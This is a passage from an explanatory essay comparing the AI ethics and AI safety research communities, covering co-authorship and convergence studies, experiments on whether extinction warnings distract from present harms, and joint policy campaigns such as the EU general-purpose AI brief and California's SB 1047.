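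Papers on the same topic can also have different aims. If a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, she wants to know which facts counted against her and whether she can correct them. An engineer who suspects that a model is hiding its goals wants to find the part of the network that represents them. Both need an explanation of a model, but a method that satisfies one may be useless to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves write that explanations in ethics help to hold someone accountable after a system fails, while in safety they are supposed to prevent the failure.

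The overlap could still be useful. Safety researchers have developed precise methods for tracing how a model produces an answer, and ethics researchers could use them to find out why a hiring model scores women lower. But the two groups would have to agree on what to look for, and a list of shared topics can't show whether they would.

### Whether the fields are converging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tested whether the two literatures are becoming more alike. They used a language tool to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. They compared the two fields' papers year by year and found that the two sets became more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper.

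They are cautious about the cause. Researchers increasingly use AI to help write their papers, which may make everyone's prose sound the same. Papers from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are a useful check, because few researchers can have been writing with chatbots then. Another possible cause is that both fields now study language models. Many earlier safety papers were about agents learning by trial and error in simulated worlds, which have little in common with ethics topics such as hiring software. A paper about chatbots that flatter their users is closer to ethics in vocabulary and subject, even if its author is mainly worried about superintelligence.

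Roytburg and Miller can't show whether co-authorship is converging in the same way, because they combined all their years into one network, where a link from 2020 counts as much as one from 2025. Calculating homophily separately for each year would show whether researchers who now study similar topics have also begun to write together.

### The two sides that both studies assume

Both teams had to assume two fields before they could measure the distance between them. The prompt printed in Roytburg and Miller's preprint allowed their language model to answer only "ethics", "safety" or "none". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge assuming a binary distinction, which they call practically useful. They also excluded the new field of sociotechnical AI safety, which brings social science into safety research, because its meaning is still unclear. That field is the most natural place to look for overlap,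 so excluding it probably made ethics and safety look further apart.

The teams also mean different things by "safety". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, where many people worry about extinction. Roytburg and Miller used only conference papers and left out preprints, where much of the newest safety research appears. Their safety group therefore includes many machine learning researchers who study interpretability or resistance to attack and may never think about extinction. Their ethics group includes people at language technology conferences who build hate speech detectors. Neither group matches the camp journalists describe.

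The most reliable finding these studies share is that researchers mostly co-author papers with others who lean the same way, even though many publish on both subjects and the fields share some of their problems. The studies do not measure beliefs, so they do not test whether people hold both concerns.

### Four ways to treat the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also classify how people deal with the tension between the fields. They distinguish four modes:

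1. Radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side, for instance by accusing the founders of AI safety of bad motives or dismissing ethics as non-technical.
2. Disengagement, in which people refuse to discuss the disagreement, often by saying that they would rather get on with the technical work.
3. Compartmentalised coexistence, in which people attend the same conferences but divide up the work. One group takes fairness, the other takes alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other.
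4. Critical bridging, in which people state clearly what they can't agree on and cooperate on the rest, for example by designing tests together.

They prefer critical bridging, but they think confrontation can be useful because it can expose hidden assumptions. They also admit that compromise might sometimes weaken regulation or help companies look more responsible than they are. They give no count of how common each mode is.

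Bridging can also mean connecting the two communities, reconciling their moral and political views, or working on problems they share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh focus on shared problems and expect that these will later bring the communities closer. Roytburg and Miller's results give reason to doubt this. If the fields already share seven kinds of risk and five kinds of remedy, shared problems have so far not been enough to get most researchers to co-author papers with the other side.

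### IASEAI, a conference for both fields

Both teams point to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit that began in 2024 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as president. At its first conference, held in Paris in February 2025, Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote and Yoshua Bengio attended, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by SRI, a University of Toronto institute. Both are prominent voices on extinction risk.

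Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference in 2026. Speakers presented an index of AI and human rights and new findings on AI and democratic values (Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*). Researchers from DFKI, a German AI research centre, presented work on safe AI and ran a workshop to encourage collaboration between disciplines (DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*).

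Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at the second conference, praise the association but point out that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks, which is close to compartmentalised coexistence. They want joint tracks, reviewers from both fields, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also propose shared benchmarks. One benchmark might test both whether a model resists jailbreaks and whether it treats different groups fairly, so that people would notice if researchers improved one result by sacrificing the other.

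The association's funding may make some ethicists wary. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) announced a recommended grant of $1.85 million, and a second notice with the same title (2026) announced another $1.95 million. The institute published the 2023 pause letter, and the Stochastic Parrots authors called the institute longtermist in their reply. A funder from one side does not determine what a conference accepts, but some people who distrust the funder may stay away, and the joint conference would then mostly attract people who already get along.

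Roytburg and Miller's method could test whether the association changes how people work, by checking whether people who first met at its conferences go on to write papers together. It is too early to tell. A search of the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference returns only 58 items.

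## Whether attention to extinction risk takes attention from present harms

AI ethics and AI safety can study the same problems and still compete for readers, hearings and grants. According to the distraction claim, AI safety has been winning at the expense of AI ethics, because talk of extinction leaves less attention and money for the harms AI does now. *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in a reply called *Big bang, low bar*). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that a focus on existential threats takes attention from more important things (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). She also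 thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity.

Talk of extinction risk could distract the public, journalists, lawmakers or research funders from present harms. Evidence about one of these groups is weak evidence about the others. For example, newspaper readers might stay just as worried about biased software while a foundation moves its grants to extinction risk.

### When one field's gain is the other's loss

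In Häggström's simple model, all attention to AI's effects goes to either safety or ethics. Attention to ethics therefore falls only if attention to safety grows by more than the total.

Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the effects of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. Then a famous open letter appears, and the number of extinction articles rises to 60.

| | Total (C) | Safety (A) | Ethics (C − A) |
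|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| After, if the total stays the same | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After, if the total grows to 160 | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| Same month, if nobody had written the letter | 130 | 20 | 110 |

Suppose newspapers run 100 articles about AI, 80 on ethics and 20 on safety, and then an open letter on extinction risk raises the number on safety to 60. If the total stays at 100, ethics loses half its coverage. If the letter makes editors more interested in AI generally, the total may grow. Ethics keeps its 80 articles if the total reaches 140, and gains 20 if it reaches 160, though its share still falls from 80 to 62.5 per cent. An ethicist who compares shares and a safety researcher who compares counts could therefore disagree about whether ethics had lost coverage, even though both had the correct figures.

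The last row covers the possibility that ethics coverage would have grown to 110 articles without the letter, because ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI. In that case the letter reduced ethics coverage by ten articles, even though coverage still rose. Nobody can observe how much coverage there would have been without the letter, so comparing the months before and after it cannot settle whether it took attention from ethics.

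The model also assigns every article to one field or the other. An article about chatbots that manipulate voters may belong to both, and the more such articles there are, the less attention one field loses when the other gains.

### The headline experiments

Researchers can see what would have happened without a treatment by running an experiment in which some people don't receive it. Hoes and Gilardi, who found that people see existential and immediate risks as distinct, ran three such experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

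In three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another only about present harms and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second, they rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

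The extinction headlines did change people's minds. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were smaller or less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
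| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by luck.

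Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one is clearly different from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, which just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The fall could be real, since bias may look less important next to the end of humanity. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a related argument, that people come to accept present harms in exchange for averting an apocalypse. But the fall was probably chance, because it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one picked at random.

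These experiments have important limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from following the news for years. They could also rate their worry about both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a government can't spend the same million pounds on both. And participants who read about extinction didn't miss an article about bias as a result, as they might if a newspaper had room for only one.

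The paper's title states without qualification that extinction narratives "do not distract", but the researchers' comments are more cautious. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Arvind Narayanan, who in 2023 had questioned whether extinction from AI was an urgent priority, responded to the paper by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby for policy had been distracted. Since 2023, he said, the two coalitions had often benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His opinion carries some weight because he had argued the other side.

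### Friedrich's student survey

An earlier and much smaller study, Daniel Friedrich's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, also found no distraction. Friedrich surveyed students in 2023 for a four-week project on an AI governance course. Some students answered questions about AI safety first, and others about bias first. If one concern displaces the other, people who have just thought about extinction should care less about bias.

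In *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Friedrich reports that thinking first about AI safety or AI bias did not reduce the perceived significance of the other, or support for policy or research funding on it. Students who started with safety were more supportive of policies against bias (a standardised effect of 0.23). Concern about one was also positively correlated with concern about the other (0.28).

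With only 82 respondents, these results are weak. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate distraction effect. Friedrich also made six comparisons, using three measures in each direction. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about one in four.

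Hoes and Gilardi's study is therefore far better evidence. Friedrich's survey adds only a test of the reverse effect, in which thinking about bias did not make students care less about safety.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a later study of a longer exposure than five headlines, a Harvard book talk in March 2026 whose audience was surveyed before and after. The results concern people's views on existential risk, including how high a priority they gave to reducing it, so they can't show whether concern about present harms fell.

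### Which warnings mobilise people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) dispute the distraction claim's assumption that extinction warnings attract a lot of public attention. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction came last in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no parallel in their own lives.

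They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are a crude measure of concern, because people can worry about something without searching for it. Still, if few people responded to warnings about extinction, the warnings are unlikely to have distracted people much from other concerns.

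This suggests a different kind of cost. If campaigners spend millions on a warning that moves hardly anyone, they waste money that might have paid for a more effective campaign about present harms. That waste also hurts safety advocates. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because public demand for regulation could then lead to rules against catastrophe as well.

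Even where present harms get more attention, AI ethics and AI safety may disagree about what that attention is for. An ethicist might welcome the extra publicity or resent it. A parent who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots, for example, may not want the organisers to treat her concern mainly as a means to another goal.

### What the newspapers printed

Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiment did not measure what editors print, what lawmakers debate or what foundations fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, makes this point, accepting the finding as evidence about individuals but leaving the question open for institutions. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

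*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9 per cent covered legal and rights-related risks. Only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks, while 13 per cent covered discrimination alone.

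These figures give a rough upper limit on how much coverage of present harms the articles about extinction could have displaced. If every one of them had replaced an article about present harms, which is very unlikely, present harms would have lost about one article in fourteen.

The count has weaknesses. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to classify the articles, and could retrieve only about a quarter of those they wanted, partly because of paywalls. They also averaged over nearly three years, which would hide a surge in the spring of 2023. And the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a passing mention, so extinction stories could be rare and still get the most prominent positions. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented journalism that gives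 prominence to claims about extinction.

Comparing outlets also suggests that coverage of extinction risk does not displace coverage of discrimination. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of American outlets, found that 36.1 per cent of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI's harms mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9 per cent of left-leaning outlets' articles.

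However, much of this coverage was not about the harms ethicists had in mind. Right-leaning outlets complained that AI was biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones covered mortgage software that rejected people of color and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Ethicists might reasonably say that their concerns lost ground in right-leaning outlets, but those outlets' politics probably explain that better than their interest in extinction does.

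### Before and after the open letters

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, looked at a wider range of indicators. Häggström summarises the result as a substantial net increase in attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters, but warns that other causes could explain it.

Google searches for prominent ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Narayanan, all critics of the extinction warnings, gained Twitter followers faster than before. Grunewald also estimated how searches for different topics moved together, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright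 fell by about the same amount, but copyright covers much more than AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

These indicators make a collapse of interest in AI ethics very unlikely. They can't rule out a smaller loss, because interest might have grown faster if the letters had never appeared, as in the last row of the table above. Follower counts are also an ambiguous measure, because many people may have followed Bender and Whittaker for their arguments against the extinction warnings. That would have made the critics better known without bringing much attention to biased software.

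Grunewald came to think that the debate about distraction was unimportant. He argued that people who agreed on the size of the risks would mostly agree on how much attention each one deserved.

### What governments and summits put first

Swoboda and colleagues examined a version of the claim that concerns governments and companies. It holds that extinction talk attracts investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, turns the public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

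They found little support for any of this. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

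One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. Its evidence about lawmakers is only a handful of examples. Even a bill that a governor vetoes takes up hearings and staff time that could have gone to something else, and nobody has counted those hours.

The best example for those who think extinction risk takes attention from present harms is the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air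 pollution to others. The comparison holds only if those other processes have time, money and political backing comparable to the summit's. If they don't, the summit did give extinction risk priority over present harms, whatever the organisers intended.

Lawmakers have also taken up the distraction claim. The House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article argues that neither framing suits the global South, and notes that misinformation had already done damage in Kenya before chatbots arrived. It objects that people in rich countries set the agenda whichever risk comes first. More attention to bias in Britain or America would not address that objection.

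### Research money

A trade-off is easiest to imagine in funding, but there is little evidence about it. Grunewald looked at the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics. In 2023 they made large grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded. On 1 November that year, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying how many years it would cover.

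So the funders of AI ethics kept supporting it in the months after the letters. But foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the letters. A proper test would need to compare the two fields' total budgets over several years, which neither Grunewald nor Swoboda and colleagues did.

Much AI safety funding comes from people who want to reduce existential risk. If they stopped worrying about AI, they would probably spend more on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, not on audits of hiring software. In Häggström's terms, their money adds to total funding instead of reducing the share for AI ethics. Some of it helps both fields. For example, the Future of Life Institute has given grants to IASEAI, the joint conference.

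Government research budgets and company teams are often fixed for the year, so work on one risk can displace work on another. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs of this kind may exist. A team that worries about bias might spend its time removing prejudiced text from training data, while a team that worries about loss of control might think that work useless. The claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms is most plausible inside organisations like these, where researchers have studied it least.

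Researchers could test whether attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms by following public funding agencies that began to support safety research in 2023 or later. If these agencies' spending on AI ethics then grew more slowly than spending at similar agencies that did not begin to support safety research, that would be good evidence of distraction.

### Who asks whom to step back

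Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though when he began his essay he had expected each side to accuse the other of taking attention. In his experience, safety researchers almost never complain about the work of ethicists, but they are annoyed by the demand that they stop talking about extinction.

Häggström found only mild examples of AI safety proponents disparaging AI ethics. The AI safety pioneer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a snide remark about AI ethics on Twitter in 2020. Geoffrey Hinton called the possibility that AI could replace humans a more serious threat than bias, but said in the same sentence that people must confront bias urgently. Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of leaving out that part when they quoted Hinton.

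There are stronger examples than these. Yudkowsky has also complained that smaller, modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone, which reverses the claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms. In 2025 some safety advocates complained that ethicists had made "safety" such a suspect word in Washington that officials would no longer listen to warnings about extinction. Andrew Critch has criticised his colleagues for dismissing lesser harms, which suggests that some of them did.

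Häggström is probably right about the general pattern, but he relied on his reading and on conversations with people mostly from his own side, not on a count. A fair test would take a large sample of articles by both groups and have readers who did not know who wrote them mark every call for the other side to be quiet.

Even a real asymmetry would not show that ethicists are more hostile. In the spring of 2023, the safety side had wide public attention and no need to ask anyone else to step back. Some ethicists had struggled for years to get funding, or had lost their jobs at companies that later spent heavily on alignment.

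The two groups also disagree about whether extinction risk is real. Most safety researchers accept that biased software harms people, even if they think extinction matters more. Whittaker calls extinction risk a "ghost story", and someone who believes that will think time spent on it is wasted, even if ethics work loses nothing. Evidence that ethics gained followers and grants after the open letters would therefore not give her a reason to stop objecting.

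Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media can harm both fields by crowding out mixed or uncertain positions and driving away newcomers, who find animosity instead of argument. If they are right, the dispute over whether one field distracts from the other may have wasted more of both fields' attention than either has taken from the other.

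## Shared policy goals and joint campaigns

People can disagree about which AI risks deserve attention and still want the same laws. The last of the two-camp story's four claims, however, is that the ethics and safety camps want different policies. Several critics have responded by listing measures that both camps could support. Campaigns for particular laws are a harder test, because organisations must decide whether to endorse a specific text, and anyone can later check which ones did.

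### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas recommend incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy. This is a legal scholars' term for agreements in which people support the same policy without settling the reasons for it. A town council, for example, might lower the speed limit outside a school because one member wants to protect children and another wants quieter streets. The approach suits cases in which people are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon but have an urgent practical problem. One precedent Stix and Maas cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted despite very different ideas about where rights come from.

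Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the two sides could cooperate. Researchers could agree to be careful about publishing work that others might misuse, whether they fear criminals exploiting vulnerable people now or far more advanced systems spreading later. They could support limits on military AI, an area where activists and lawyers from both sides had already worked together for years. They could oppose AI-generated disinformation. They could also support restrictions on surveillance and manipulation, either to protect people from companies that track and steer them today or to stop one generation from using AI to lock in its values forever.

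The proposal assumes that a united community influences policy more than a divided one. Stix and Maas offer three historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology, Drexler and Smalley, caricatured the field, which they think lost a chance to promote responsible development as a result. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles also maintained broad consensus and helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting them.

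These are not cases of two camps agreeing on a rule for different reasons. The missile scientists come closest, because they agreed on concrete policy goals, but they also shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence worked. Ethicists and safety researchers share no comparable theory of AI.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves the reasons unsettled may break when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out how far the agreement extends. It may also end a debate too early, if two groups settle on one policy when further argument would have led both to a better one. The worst outcome would be an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which would hide the disagreement without committing anyone to act. They therefore want agreements to name a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with listed safety tests.

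### Three lists of shared policies

Three articles by critics of the dichotomy propose specific measures. Brauner and Chan ended their 2023 essay with four, and Tokson and colleagues published theirs in April 2024. Arnold and Toner (2024), both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave the longest list that August in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*. They think the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" leaves technology lobbyists unopposed.

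| Measure | Brauner and Chan | Tokson and colleagues | Arnold and Toner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent audits of AI labs | Government screening of models; compulsory red-teaming | Independent audits, with a public body to oversee the auditors |
| Disclosure | None | None | Training data, internal test results, risk management |
| Incident tracking | None | None | A public system with powers to investigate |
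| Liability | None | Tort liability for downstream harm | Clear rules on who is responsible |
| Measurement | None | None | Public investment in the science of testing AI |
| Public expertise | More public funding for research outside industry | None | Better pay, faster hiring, properly funded agencies |
| Computing power | Democratic oversight of computing power and data | None | None |
| Other | Human oversight of critical decisions; avoiding uses such as lethal autonomous weapons | Rules on who owns and governs AI companies | None |

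Some kind of outside check is the only policy on all three lists. The authors weren't trying to write the same list, so an omission doesn't mean they disagree. But if the two camps clearly agreed on a set of policies, we might expect three attempts to describe it to overlap more.

None of the articles gives much evidence that people in both camps want these measures. Brauner and Chan infer their list from common causes they see behind both kinds of harm. Tokson and colleagues reason about what each law would do. They argue, for instance, that rules about corporate ownership would help ensure that AI labs obey domestic law and would also discourage a race to release unsafe models.

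Arnold and Toner come closest to reporting what people in the two camps think. They cite their own research and conversations with advocates "across the spectrum of concern". They say both camps have called for independent audits and seem to agree broadly that developers should be liable for unreasonably risky AI. They don't say how many people they spoke to or name any of them.

Public documents support part of their account. The 2023 pause letter, which safety advocates organised, called for independent audits and liability for harm. The following month, a policy brief by Timnit Gebru and other prominent ethicists said that developers should not be able to escape responsibility by adding a legal disclaimer to their products. People from each side had therefore called for holding developers accountable for harm before anyone proposed an alliance on that basis.

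Agreement on measurement is weaker. Arnold and Toner complain that companies can pick flattering results because there are few standard, reproducible tests of what an AI system can do. The ethicists warn in their brief that no stable evaluation method captures the range of risks, and that narrow benchmarks could turn scrutiny into a box-ticking exercise. They oppose letting regulators endorse such benchmarks and want civil society and others outside industry to help decide what to test.

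Both groups could support more research on testing. However, a law would have to say which tests a company must pass, and checks for stereotypes about many groups in many countries would then compete for auditors' time with checks on whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A law that required "audits" without specifying the tests would be close to the vague agreement that Stix and Maas warn against.

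### Measures that divide people

Some measures appeal to only one side. Laws often use the computing power used in training a model to decide whether to regulate it. This is a reasonable proxy for people who fear the most capable systems, but a poor one for those worried about unfair decisions. If a law covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would not apply to fraud-detection software that a benefits office trained for $200,000, however many families the software wrongly flagged.

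People disagree about whether to restrict open models, which anyone can download and change. Restrictions might contain a dangerous AI, but Richards and colleagues warned that they might also strengthen a few companies. Tokson and colleagues, who want regulation to be common ground, suggest that some laws on present harms might also deter open-source development. They see this as an advantage, but many people who worry about the power of technology companies would disagree.

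A pause in training more powerful models does not directly affect the models already in use, so an ethicist mainly concerned with discriminatory hiring software would still have to fight that software during the pause. Safety advocates have been divided too. Häggström recalls that talk of slowing AI down was "more or less taboo" among them until about 2022 because they feared looking like Luddites.

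Bans on particular uses of AI can divide or unite the camps, depending on the use. A ban on police use of face recognition would protect people from wrongful arrest but would barely affect a laboratory training an AI it couldn't control. Lethal autonomous weapons raise both concerns, which is presumably why they appear in Brauner and Chan's essay and among the areas that Stix and Maas propose.

### The European campaign on general-purpose AI

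In spring 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the two camps had a chance to agree on a specific measure. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 put most duties on "high-risk" AI and defined risk by how people use a system. Software for screening job applicants could count as high-risk, but a general-purpose model with no particular use would not. Companies that built products on such a model would have to comply with the rules, while its developer could largely avoid them.

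Seven people, led by Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, set out the objections in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). Companies that buy a model usually can't inspect its training data or see what its developer failed to test. If the data made the model hostile to religious minorities, for example, every product built on it could inherit the flaw. Gebru and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to cover a model's whole life, starting with data collection. They also objected to a later version of the text, from the EU's member states, that would have excused developers who told users in the instructions not to use the model for high-risk purposes.

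The AI Now Institute announced the brief with more than 50 signatories, and the printed list has 63 individuals and nine organisations. Most of the individuals work on present harms, including Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, both critics of the extinction warnings. But about eleven belong on the safety side, judging by their employers and published work. Six of these worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the others included Häggström and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Another ten individuals came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and The Future Society, whose work is harder to place on either side.

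Gebru criticised the pause letter on 31 March, and Hendrycks's organisation published the extinction statement on 30 May. Between these dates, while the press was describing a feud, Gebru and Hendrycks signed the same demands on a law that would apply across the European Union.

The brief that the safety researchers signed focuses on the ethicists' concerns. It discusses hate speech, leaks of private data, mass surveillance and mistaken identifications by the police, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. The safety researchers may have signed because they share those concerns, or because duties on developers would help against the risks they care about most. Their signatures are good evidence that they wanted the measure, but weak evidence of their reasons. They also signed as individuals, and none of the nine organisations on the list is a safety organisation.

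The Future of Life Institute pursued the same goal separately. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning by ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, that excluding general-purpose systems would shift the burden of compliance from developers to users. So the two sides shared a conclusion and one reason for it, that the rules should apply to whoever can fix the problem.

Gebru and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute (2023) both wanted the Act to define general-purpose AI broadly enough to cover more than chatbots, but they differed about which problems needed fixing. Gebru and colleagues had in mind statistical models that hospitals use to predict illness or that governments use to allocate benefits. The Future of Life Institute wanted the law to cover systems that can act, for instance by making dangerous chemicals, or plan over long periods. A single definition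 could satisfy both groups as long as nobody had to rank the two dangers.

Signing the brief required little agreement about reasons. AlgorithmWatch signed it as an organisation, and two of its staff signed as individuals. But in its own call for rules on general-purpose AI, AlgorithmWatch dismissed talk of large language models bringing doom as a "red herring" that distracts from the harm people really suffer. Hendrycks, whose organisation was about to ask the world to make preventing extinction a priority, also signed the brief.

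The Act the EU eventually adopted puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. The brief may have helped, but the member states had already accepted some such duties and the European Parliament was considering its own, so the signatories were not solely responsible.

### California's SB 1047

The roles were reversed in California in 2024, when safety advocates set the initial agenda and ethicists had to decide whether to join. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047 with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security California Action, which works on economic justice; and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns against AI harms.

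The bill contained almost everything on the three lists of shared policies. According to an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version would have required developers to:

- write a safety protocol before training a model, and be able to shut down any copies they controlled;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- obtain a certificate from an independent auditor every model would need from 2028.

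A new state division would have accredited the auditors and published anonymised incident reports. The attorney general could have sued developers, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a model covered by the law.

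However, the bill applied these tools to only one set of dangers. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and it aimed to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, catastrophic cyberattacks, serious crimes by an AI acting on its own, and other harms as grave. A hiring tool that rejected every woman who applied would not have counted as such a harm, even if it ran on a covered model. The five-member board supervising the new division would have had seats reserved for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, but none for people subject to decisions made by AI systems.

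The committee's register of supporters reflects this emphasis. Judging again by names and published work, 13 of the 39 organisations in favour were safety organisations, including Redwood Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT, and none was a research institute devoted to AI ethics.

| Organisations backing the text | European brief, April 2023 | SB 1047, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics research | 6 | 0 |
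| AI safety | 0 | 13 |
| Others | 3 | 26 |
| Total | 9 | 39 |

Others might classify two or three of these organisations differently, but the contrast would remain. The AI Now Institute, DAIR and Data & Society all signed the European brief, but none of them is on the Californian register, for or against. Their absence doesn't show that they opposed the bill, and research institutes may have other reasons not to lobby a state legislature. Still, student groups in Massachusetts registered their support. The ethics institutes most likely didn't consider the bill important to their work.

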